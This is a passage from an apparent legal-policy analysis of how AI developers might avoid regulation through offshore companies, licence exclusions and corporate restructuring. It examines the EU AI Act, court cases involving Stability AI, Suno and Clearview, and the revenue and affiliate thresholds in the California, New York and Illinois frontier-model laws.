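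Companies could exploit such a category too, by moving a model into a friendly foundation to get lighter duties and freedom from fines. The rule that a steward cannot also be the manufacturer would help only if regulators checked who controlled the foundation and who profited from the model. The category would also suit some models better than others. A security flaw in free software can usually be repaired with an update, which the steward is well placed to coordinate, but no steward could do the same for a dangerous model that people had already downloaded.

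## Offshore entities

A nonprofit cannot pay profits to owners, so a developer that wants to do this can instead base an ordinary company in another country. The law where victims and regulators are based may then not apply to what the developer did. Even if it does, the courts there may lack jurisdiction, the authority to decide a case against that developer. A court that does decide the case may be unable to enforce its judgment because the developer keeps its assets in a country that will not cooperate.

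Developers have ordinary reasons to incorporate abroad, including tax, founders who live there and investors who want a neutral legal system. Most of the companies in the disputes below were foreign from the start, so they did not practise organisational arbitrage, but their cases suggest how much a developer could gain by moving abroad.

### The reach of the AI Act

Under Article 2(1) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market has a provider's duties, wherever they are established. For AI systems, the Act goes further and applies if the output is used in the EU. For example, it covers a company in Singapore that scores loan applications for a bank in Madrid, even though the system never leaves Singapore.

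A developer cannot escape EU rules by keeping its model on servers abroad. The European Commission considers that a developer places a model on the market when it first offers the model in the EU through an online interface, cloud service, app or chatbot. In the Commission's view, even a model that the developer uses only in its internal processes can count as placed on the market, if those processes are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

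Yew and colleagues predict that firms will put an intermediary between the AI and the EU customer, like the employee abroad who draws up the shortlist in the earlier recruitment example. Ordinary software might also work as the intermediary. A firm could use AI outside the EU to label the speech, images and sound in a video, have a simple rule-based program merge the labels into one tag, and send only the tag to European users. Yew and colleagues point out that, despite the Act's recital against circumvention, a firm could still dispute whether an AI system produced the final output. That argument would be more convincing if the employee reread every application than if they approved whatever the model ranked highest. If the firm had also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the Commission's view of internal use might bring the model under the Act anyway.

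Under the EU's AI Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market there, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers the AI Office's questions, but the Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to the provider. Data protection law has a similar arrangement, and in 2021 an English judge held that a representative under that law was not liable for the foreign company's breaches. A representative who believes that the provider is breaking the AI Act must resign and tell the AI Office why, which warns the regulator but leaves it without that contact.

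### Excluding Europe by licence

Suppose company A in Singapore develops a general-purpose model and supplies it to company B in Brazil, which builds it into a customer-service system. As long as B sells the system only in Brazil, A has no duties under the AI Act. If B starts selling the system in Spain, the Commission considers A's model to be on the EU market too, with A as its provider, even if A has never dealt with anyone in Europe.

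A can avoid this by excluding the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover building the model into systems meant for the EU. If B still sells in Spain, B becomes the provider of the model and probably also of the system.

This at least leaves the Commission with a provider that has customers in Europe. But B did not train the model and may know little about its data, testing or weaknesses, which a provider has to document. B could ask A for the information, but A has no duty under the Act to supply it. A sensible company in B's position would either stay out of Spain or demand the documents before signing the contract, so A may also lose customers outside Europe because of the exclusion.

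Some developers already use such terms. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licences for several of its Hunyuan models and forbids use there. Meta withheld the licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from people living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, but allowed Europeans to use products that other companies had built on those models. That exception fits poorly with the Commission's guideline, under which an exclusion relieves the developer of its duties only if it covers such products.

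Neither licence proves that its author wanted to escape the AI Act. When Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold models from the EU, its main concern was reportedly whether data protection law let it train on Europeans' data.

The Commission's guideline also leaves open whether the developer has to block downloads that the licence forbids. Anyone in Paris may still be able to download the model from a public website. A court could decide that a prohibition the developer never enforces is not "unequivocal". The developer would then be a provider, and the open-source exemption would not apply, because a licence that excludes a whole continent is not free and open.

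A's exclusion would also be less convincing if A collected a fee on each of B's Spanish sales. A would be relying on its own description of its role, as Uber did, while earning money from an activity it denies taking part in.

### Where the training took place

Copyright law is territorial, meaning that each country's law governs copying within its borders. A developer could therefore train its model in a country with permissive rules and offer the finished model everywhere else.

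The leading case is *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty alleged that Stability AI had copied millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, but dropped this claim for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. The cloud computers that Stability AI used were elsewhere, as William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. Nothing suggests that Stability AI chose them to avoid British law.

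British law prohibits importing an article if the importer has reason to know that making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, a rule Parliament wrote with pirated goods in mind. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article. According to Adde (2026), the High Court accepted that a model's weights can be an "article" even though they are intangible, but held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an "infringing copy" because they had never contained copies of the photographs. New Law Journal's *AI copyright clash* concludes that training abroad may avoid liability in Britain if the model stores no copies.

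That lesson may not last, because the judge allowed Getty to appeal. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she explained that the point was new and that reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a developer could be liable for bringing a model into Britain no matter where it trained the model.

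Getty did win part of its trade mark claim, because early versions of the model had produced images with imitation Getty watermarks for users in the United Kingdom. The place of training made no difference to that claim. Training outside Britain has protected Stability AI from British copyright law, but Getty has also sued it for copyright infringement in the United States, first in Delaware, where the two sides disputed jurisdiction for more than two years, and then in California.

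A German court went much further against Suno, an American music generator whose models were trained in the United States on recordings taken from YouTube. In July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for the rights society GEMA. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls this the first European decision to impose German copyright liability for training done entirely outside the EU. The court applied American law to the American copying, decided for itself that the "fair use" defence did not cover it, and ordered Suno to stop copying six songs in the United States for training. Suno faces a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

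The ruling is narrow because the court took jurisdiction over the American training under a statute that gives collecting societies a special right to sue in Germany. A photographer or a record label could not rely on that statute. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* reports that Suno is considering an appeal. An American judge would also be unlikely to enforce a German order about conduct in America, particularly if American courts found the same training lawful, so Germany's leverage comes from Suno's German customers.

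The AI Act takes a different approach from both courts. Under Recital 106, a provider should have the required copyright policy wherever the training took place. Yew and colleagues consider it unresolved whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. If it does not, the policy of a developer that trains outside the EU may contain very little.

### Which courts can hear the case

Most European countries let victims sue a foreign company in the place where they suffered harm. American courts ask whether the company deliberately directed its conduct at the state where the victim is suing. In 2025 a federal appeal court let a Californian sue Shopify, a Canadian company that processes payments for online shops, for allegedly installing tracking software on his phone. Shopify argued that it had not singled out the state, but the court found it enough that Shopify allegedly knew the phone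 was in California.

On that reasoning, an offshore company that runs a chatbot for paying Californians would struggle to avoid the jurisdiction of California's courts, because it deals with each user directly. A developer that has only published its model's weights might avoid it more easily, because it often cannot tell where its users are.

A regulator's authority depends on how far its statute extends, so whether it has jurisdiction and whether its law applies are largely the same question. Regulators have tested the reach of their statutes most thoroughly against Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the public internet and sells access to a search engine for them. A police officer uploads a picture of a suspect and gets back similar faces with links to their sources. Clearview has tens of billions of images, inevitably including many of Europeans.

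In May 2022 the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Clearview £7.5 million. It also ordered the company to delete its data on UK residents, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. A tribunal cancelled both decisions in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security bodies, whose work it considered outside the law's scope.

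The ICO won on appeal. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that a private company does not share the exclusion for state activities merely because it serves foreign states. British data law covers foreign companies if their use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the United Kingdom. The tribunal also held that using software to collect and sort data automatically for possible later use can count as monitoring, even if no person is watching, and that the law applies to a company whose customers do the monitoring.

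An overseas AI developer could therefore come under British data law without a British office or customer. But the tribunal was interpreting a statute about personal data, and its reasoning would not help someone complaining that an offshore model gave bad advice.

The case also shows how long jurisdiction disputes can take. The Upper Tribunal returned the case to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand (RPC, *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law*, 2026). By then, almost three and a half years had passed since the fine (5 Essex Chambers, *The Data Brief*). In December 2025 Clearview received permission to go to the Court of Appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

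### Fines that nobody collects

Clearview has received similar fines within the EU.

| Authority | Fine | Other orders |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Delete data on people in Italy, stop collecting it and appoint an EU representative |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | Delete data on people in Greece and stop collecting it |
| France, 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in France and delete it within two months |
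| France, 2023 | €5.2 million | None; this was a penalty for ignoring the order of 2022 |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more |

These fines total €95.7 million. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb reported that Clearview had contested only the British fine and had ignored the EU authorities. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable and said it had no place of business or customers in the EU. The Dutch regulator responded by considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, pointing out that Clearview's managers could face arrest if they travelled to Europe. As with Glovo, the threat to individuals may be stronger than the threat to the company.

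American claimants have done much better against Clearview because their courts can reach its assets. In 2022 Clearview settled a case in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide. In 2025 a federal judge approved a second settlement, over Illinois's biometric privacy law. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so it promised the claimants a 23 per cent stake in the company. The stake was then valued at about $52 million.

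Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, has met the same resistance. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring a request for information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan's lawyer said the site would not pay. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that Ofcom's demands violated its rights under the US Constitution. In December Ofcom fined AVS Group, a Belize company with 18 pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks and £50,000 for not answering its questions. AVS had added some checks, but Ofcom judged them too easy to get round.

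These fines are hard to collect because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties or taxes. Most American states do enforce a foreign judgment for damages if the foreign court had jurisdiction and followed a fair procedure, but their statutes exclude fines. A developer that moves abroad may therefore be better protected against a regulator's fines than against damages claims from the people it injures.

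Treaties offer limited help in enforcing judgments against offshore developers. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 binds the EU and, since July 2025, the United Kingdom, and requires courts to enforce many of each other's civil judgments. It excludes privacy and most intellectual property disputes. For physical injuries, the convention's main ground for enforcement applies only if the act that directly caused the harm happened in the country whose court gave the judgment, so an offshore developer would argue that it designed, trained and published its model at home. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and China has not signed it.

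### Shell companies behind fake nude images

Operators of "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, come closest to deliberately using offshore companies to avoid stricter rules. Some run the business from one country through a company in another, and the people behind it can be hard to find.

In October 2025 a teenager in New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, one of the best-known of these apps. She was 14 when boys at her school used the app on her photographs. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, but her lawyers believe that a brother and sister in Belarus run it. Months later the lawyers were still trying to deliver the court papers. She can name a company but does not know for certain who controls it, and if she wins, the court may find nothing to seize.

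San Francisco's city attorney has had more success. He sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in 2024, and within a year ten had shut down or blocked visitors from California. One operator, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudify site, £55,000. The site had already blocked British visitors. This is a real improvement for people in California and Britain, but a site that blocks them can still process their photographs for users elsewhere.

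A claimant with enough money can instead sue where the company is registered. The court there has clear jurisdiction and doesn't need foreign help to enforce its orders. Meta did this in June 2025, when it sued Joy Timeline HK in Hong Kong to stop it advertising nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram. Few teenagers could pay for such a lawsuit, and it would achieve little if the company had no assets in its home jurisdiction either.

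### App stores, payment firms and published weights

An offshore developer can ignore a fine more easily than the loss of its customers. To earn money from people in a country, it usually needs an app store to distribute its product, a payment firm to collect subscriptions and a cloud company to supply computing power. Those firms often have staff and assets in that country, and little reason to risk either for one developer. In the UK, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it.

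In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to both companies as unlawful content.

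A small change to the earlier algebra shows when this works. Let C again be the cost of complying and F the fine. Let q be the probability that the authority can collect the fine, and L the profit that the developer expects to lose because intermediaries may cut it off. A developer that cares only about expected cost will comply if

qF + L > C.

On the earlier figures, if the authority has only a 1 per cent chance of collecting the €15 million fine, the expected fine is €150,000. That is less than the €400,000 cost of compliance, so the fine alone won't make the developer comply. If the developer also earns €4 million a year in Europe and has a 25 per cent chance of losing it, L is €1 million, and compliance is clearly cheaper.

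Intermediaries have little hold over a developer that publishes its weights and earns nothing in Europe. Italy's order against DeepSeek affected the company's own service, but Italians could still download its models or use them through other companies. A regulator can ask a platform such as Hugging Face to remove a model, which would stop many casual users but not people who already have a copy.

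Intermediaries can also make mistakes or be deceived. In 2024 The Guardian traced payments for ClothOff to a London company that claimed to sell design products. The app stores and most social networks eventually banned ClothOff, but people could still use it through its website. Relying on private firms can harm lawful developers too, because a payment firm may drop a small foreign customer after a complaint without checking whether the customer broke any law.

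### Competition between states

A developer can move only if some country offers it better terms. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that governments compete through their rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property, while companies exploit this competition and try to influence the rules. Copyright gives the clearest examples. Japan has allowed most copying for machine learning since 2019, and Singapore in 2021 adopted a broad exception that contracts cannot override. Both countries wanted to attract research and investment, and neither had to tolerate dangerous products to do so.

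Lancieri and colleagues argue that if each country writes its own rules, companies can look for the most lenient, but that common rules require governments to give up some of the advantages they are competing for. They expect countries with similar interests to form clubs with shared rules, but they also expect the high stakes to make this difficult, which may push governments towards isolation instead. They base their argument on episodes from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing, so their claims about AI are predictions.

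Moving offshore helps a developer less if it still sells in a large market. An AI company in Singapore that sells in France has to follow the AI Act just as one in Paris does, so lenient rules at home help mainly with activities that stay there, such as training. That probably explains why copyright features so heavily in these disputes, while no frontier developer is known to have moved abroad to escape a safety rule.

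The country that a developer leaves may also object. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, after American officials looked into a US venture capital firm's investment in it. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December. Within weeks, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology. The dispute concerned investment and technology transfer rather than harm to users, but it showed that a developer's founders, engineers and earlier research may still be subject to the laws of the country it left, even after it has registered a company elsewhere.

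## Rules that look at function, control and the whole corporate group

A developer gains little from redrafting its contracts or splitting its company if a rule applies based on what a party does and controls (a functional test) or counts a company together with its affiliates (an aggregation rule). Laws in other industries have long used both approaches, but AI laws have only begun to.

### Who has to prove control

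A functional test depends on evidence that the company usually holds. Suppose a subsidiary's model injures someone who believes that the parent company ordered its release. Emails inside the group would show whether it did, but the victim may never see them, and careful managers may never have written them. A victim who has to prove the parent's control loses whenever such evidence is missing. The law could instead presume control from something outsiders can check, such as full ownership, so that the parent has to prove that the subsidiary decided for itself. This would also give the group a reason to keep records of who decided what.

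California's ABC test, which puts the burden of proof on the business, supports this approach. Uber and Lyft escaped the test only by changing the law. However, a parent that did not interfere with its subsidiary may have no records to prove it.

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier models, shifts the burden of proof when an employee claims that a developer punished them for reporting a danger. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way anyway. The law contains no similar presumption about who developed a model or who controls a subsidiary.

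### Fixed lists and open standards

A statute might treat a company as a model's developer if it meets any two of four criteria: it employs the researchers, owns the chips, holds the rights in the weights or approves the release. A corporate group could put the researchers in one subsidiary, the chips in a second, the rights in the weights in a third and the release committee in a fourth, so that no subsidiary met two criteria. If the legislature added a fifth criterion, the group could restructure again to avoid it.

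The statute could instead name whoever has "effective control" over the model's development. The group would gain nothing from its four subsidiaries, because a court could find that the parent directed them all. But the phrase might also cover a cloud company that can switch off a training run, or an investor with a veto over the budget. Such companies and investors couldn't be sure whether the statute covered them until a court had decided a similar case, and some might refuse to deal with AI developers as a result.

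The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that detailed rules cost more to write and open standards cost more to apply, so detailed rules are worth writing for situations that come up often. By that reasoning, an open standard suits frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and their structures differ. But so few companies will produce few court cases, so it could remain unclear for years how courts will apply the standard. The thousands of small developers who fine-tune models have more need of a fixed numerical threshold that they can check without a lawyer.

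California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained an open standard aimed at organisational arbitrage. It would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable if the companies had designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that structure hindered collecting penalties or damages or enforcing an injunction. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under it to customers in exchange for access to the developer's products.

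The clause would have improved on ordinary veil piercing, because the state would not have had to show fraud or that the parent completely dominated the subsidiary. But the attorney general would still have had to prove purpose, and most groups can point to a tax or financing reason for any subsidiary. The clause also applied only to the attorney general's own lawsuits. No court tested it, and the legislature left it out of SB 53 a year later.

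### Three state laws with one threshold

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier models. All three are licensing rules only in the wide sense. Their thresholds are "materially identical", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and they rest on four definitions:

- A **frontier model** is a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer.
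- A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained such a model or started to.
- An **affiliate** of a company is anyone who controls it, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries".
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

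Because of the words about intermediaries, a group cannot escape the count by placing a holding company between the parent and the laboratory.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments in each release report, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models.

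In California and New York, only large frontier developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold, can be fined for breaking these duties. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot fine it under these provisions.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
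| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must disclose their owners | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first to require independent audits of this kind. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the current, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

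The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "person" to include any nongovernmental "group of persons acting in concert". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same wording, but SB 53 does not define the term. A collective that trained a frontier model without forming a company would therefore be a frontier developer in New York and Illinois, although its members might still be impossible to find.

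The disclosure duty makes ownership easier to trace. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer that is privately held, or has a privately held parent, must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or has held one in the past five years. It must file again if ownership of the model changes. But only a company already over the revenue threshold has to file, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a negligible sum for a frontier laboratory.

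### An $80 million laboratory and its parent

Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model and earns $80 million a year, and its parent, a software company, earns $450 million. Each is below the $500 million threshold on its own, but together they earn $530 million, so the laboratory is a large frontier developer. It has to publish a safety plan and can face fines. The parent does not become a frontier developer, because it has never trained a model.

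Suppose that $40 million of the laboratory's revenue comes from its parent, which uses the model in its own products. Group accounts normally leave out sales between related companies, which would reduce the total to $490 million. The California law uses the gross revenue that the companies "collectively had", but does not specify whether this includes such sales. A group this close to the threshold could adopt the reading it prefers unless the attorney general objected.

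The parent could also try to end the affiliation by selling half the laboratory to a partner. Whether this works depends on who then controls the laboratory, and the California Legislature did not define control. The two owners could divide votes and board seats in a way that might leave neither clearly in charge.

The parent seems to have little reason to sell half of a valuable business to avoid duties that mostly require it to pay for documents large laboratories already produce. Because the fine is at most $1 million per violation, the second premise of the argument for arbitrage, that restructuring costs less than compliance, probably fails. This would change if a state attached heavy damages or a true licence to the same threshold.

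Aggregation also has a limited effect, because California counts affiliates' revenue only to decide whether a laboratory is large, and it fines only the laboratory. If the laboratory has no assets, the attorney general would need to pierce the corporate veil to collect from the parent, a problem that the clause in SB 1047 tried to solve.

### What the revenue test misses

A cloud company might own 30 per cent of a laboratory, supply all its chips and sell its model to thousands of businesses. Unless those ties amount to control, the cloud company is not an affiliate and its revenue does not count towards the threshold. New York's disclosure rule would reveal the stake only if the laboratory already exceeded that threshold.

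A laboratory that licenses its model to an unrelated distributor for $80 million a year has revenue of $80 million, even if the distributor earns $2 billion from the model. The distributor is not a frontier developer because it did not train the model. A buyer who acquires a finished model may also not be a frontier developer, unless a court decides that it "initiated the training" by ordering the work. The EU's definition of a provider is broader and includes anyone who has a model developed and markets it under their own name.

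A well-funded laboratory may have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, reportedly raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had sold a product. Nothing suggests that it stayed out of the market to avoid regulation. But if it trained a frontier model for internal use, it would not count as a large frontier developer until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

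New York's original law would have covered such a company. It applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. California legislators had raised their revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, and had removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, which the legislature can ignore.

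The revenue test can also cover too many companies. If one investment fund controls two start-ups that have never dealt with each other, the revenue of both counts towards the threshold. A small laboratory may take on a full set of duties because a large retailer buys it. The retailer's money does make those duties easier to afford, which is a reasonable argument for counting its revenue.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

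Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a different test, which would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative.

They begin with the weaknesses of a threshold based on training computation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Computation is also hard to count, because a regulator has to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data. They argue that a threshold based on dangerous abilities would be worse,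 because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that do not come from any single model, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the systems that monitor safety. They compare this with banking, where one procedural failure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, it makes sense to regulate medicines one by one, because a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through anything the manufacturer does later.

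The tests would sort three imaginary laboratories differently. Each has trained a frontier model.

| Laboratory | Revenue over $500 million, with affiliates | New York's original spending test | Ball and Ramakrishnan's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $80 million; parent earns $450 million; spends $300 million on research, half of it on computation | Large | Large | Not covered |
| Earns nothing; spends $1.5 billion on research, including $800 million on computation | Not large | Large | Covered |
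| Earns $200 million; spends $400 million on research, while a partner supplies $700 million of free computation | Not large | Depends on whether the free computation counts | Depends on whether the free computation counts |

Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a laboratory is building, and counting planned spending avoids the one-year delay. But accountants can label the same salary as research or as product support, and a partner can pay for the chips. A developer that found a much cheaper training method could also reach the frontier while spending less than $1 billion.

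Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate the objection that developers would divide their spending among several companies. They reply that the law already has four techniques for dealing with this, and that these should work even better here because there are so few frontier companies that evasion would be obvious. The four techniques differ considerably in what they can do.

- *Veil piercing* decides who pays a debt, and does not by itself add two companies' spending together.
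- *Substantive consolidation* lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies. Courts use it sparingly. In the Owens Corning bankruptcy, a federal appeal court refused it in 2005, partly because lenders had relied on the companies being separate.
- *The integrated enterprise test* comes from labour law and is the closest match. Courts use it to decide whether several companies are really one employer, by looking at shared operations, common management, central control of employment and common ownership.
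- *Common control tests* in banking law apply by statute to every company that owns a bank.

Federal discrimination law in the United States exempts employers with fewer than 15 employees. Courts disagree about whether to use the integrated enterprise test to count a small company's staff together with those of its larger group. In *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), a federal appeal court declined to do so. It would combine the staff only if a creditor could pierce the veil, if the parent had directed the discrimination, or if the group had split itself up to get under the threshold. The last exception covers deliberate arbitrage, but someone has to prove that the group split up for that purpose.

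The reply is therefore strongest if the legislature writes aggregation into the statute rather than leaving it to judges. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording refers to an "individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates, though they say elsewhere that a rule could cover closely related groups. The three states have already written aggregation into their laws. These laws combine a computation threshold with duties that concern the whole company, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step.

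Ball and Ramakrishnan take a second objection more seriously: if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, a rule for the largest companies would miss most of the danger. They concede that entity-based regulation might then be inadequate, though they think it would still be needed for the most advanced systems. They admit that they have no "very good answer" for the less advanced ones. They think restrictions on owning powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they put more weight on protecting critical infrastructure. SB 53 also includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

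This concession covers the developers most likely to escape the rules. A small team that adapts a published model, or a collective with no revenue, is far below any threshold designed for a leading laboratory, so it does not need to restructure to avoid them.

### The "undertaking" in EU competition law

EU competition law has the most developed answer to companies that use subsidiaries to avoid liability. Its prohibitions apply to an "undertaking", which means an economic unit and can include several legal persons. If a subsidiary joins a cartel, the European Commission can fine the parent too, as long as the parent had decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of the whole undertaking's turnover, so a group cannot lower it by running its part in the cartel through a small subsidiary.

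In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the EU's top court confirmed the presumption that a parent owning all of a subsidiary's shares exercises decisive influence over it. To hold the parent liable, the Commission doesn't need evidence that the parent knew about a cartel the subsidiary joined. The parent can try to prove that the subsidiary acted independently, but seldom succeeds. In 2021 the court applied the same presumption to Goldman Sachs, whose investment fund had held all the votes, though not all the shares, in a cable manufacturer that took part in a cartel.

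A German case from the same period shows what can happen without such a rule. In 2014 Germany's competition authority fined sausage makers for fixing prices. German law then attached the fine to the legal entity. Two of the companies transferred their business to others in their corporate group and ceased to exist, and in 2016 the authority had to drop fines of €128 million. The loophole that allowed this organisational arbitrage became known in Germany as the "sausage gap". Parliament closed it in 2017 with a rule based on the economic unit, which let the authority fine parents and successors.

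The EU court reached a similar result for damages in *Skanska* (2019). Finnish companies had bought members of an asphalt cartel, dissolved them and carried on their business. The court held that the buyers had to compensate the cartel's victims, because otherwise companies could escape liability by restructuring.

The doctrine can punish a parent company, and so its shareholders, for conduct that nobody at the parent knew about. Lawyers have long complained that because almost no one rebuts the presumption, it is close to strict liability. The doctrine also requires ownership or influence, so it would not cover a cloud company that is only a laboratory's supplier.

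AI law uses only part of this approach. The AI Act's maximum fines rise with a provider's worldwide turnover, but the Act does not specify whether a parent company's turnover counts. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2025 that it does count towards the maximum fine under data protection law, and that ruling may influence how judges read the AI Act.

### Bank holding companies

American banking law defines control using both a fixed threshold and an open standard. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25 per cent of any class of voting shares or controls the election of most of the directors. Below those thresholds, the Federal Reserve can still find that the company has a "controlling influence" over the bank. Since 2020 it has published presumptions to make these findings more predictable. The more voting shares an investor holds, the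 fewer directors it can appoint and the less business it can do with the bank before it is presumed to have control. A state could define control of an AI laboratory in the same way, and the cloud company with 30 per cent of the shares and a large supply contract would then count as an affiliate.

A company that controls a bank comes under the Federal Reserve's supervision, can enter only certain other businesses and must support the bank financially if it gets into trouble. The last duty directly addresses the problem of thinly funded subsidiaries, because the parent's obligation to support the bank exists before anything goes wrong.

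Companies avoided the Act mostly by exploiting definitions other than that of control. At first it covered only companies with two or more banks, so large banks set up holding companies that owned just one, until Congress closed that gap in 1970. The amended Act defined a bank as a business that both took deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans. Companies then bought banks and had them stop one of the two activities. The Federal Reserve tried to widen the definition, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that it had no power to do so. Congress changed the definition the next year but let many of the existing "nonbank banks" continue.

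The frontier laws could develop the same weakness. A group that cannot hide its affiliates may find it easier to keep its model under the threshold of 10^26 operations, which regulators in these states cannot change on their own.

### The 50 per cent rule

US sanctions use a simpler test. The Treasury freezes the property of people and companies on a published list, and treats any entity as frozen too if listed parties together own at least 50 per cent of it. The rule follows ownership through chains of companies, with results that depend on each link:

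- A listed person owns 50 per cent of company A, which owns 50 per cent of company B. Both are frozen, even though the person's share of B's profits may be only a quarter.
- A listed person owns 25 per cent of A and 25 per cent of B, which each own half of company C. None of the three is frozen, although the person's indirect share of C is also a quarter.

With a 50 per cent threshold, banks and exporters can easily tell whether a company is covered if they know who owns it, but owners can also tell exactly how much to sell. A listed person can cut a stake to 49 per cent and keep a great deal of influence, because the automatic rule depends on ownership, not control. The Treasury can respond by listing the company by name. When it lifted sanctions on the Russian metals group En+ in 2019, it required Oleg Deripaska to reduce his stake from about 70 per cent to below 45 per cent, and also required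 independent directors and limits on his votes.

Under American export controls, the Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology, including advanced chips. For a long time, a legally separate subsidiary of an organisation on the list was not covered unless the list named it too. On 29 September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the "Affiliates Rule", which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year* describes this as closing a loophole and bringing export controls into line with sanctions.

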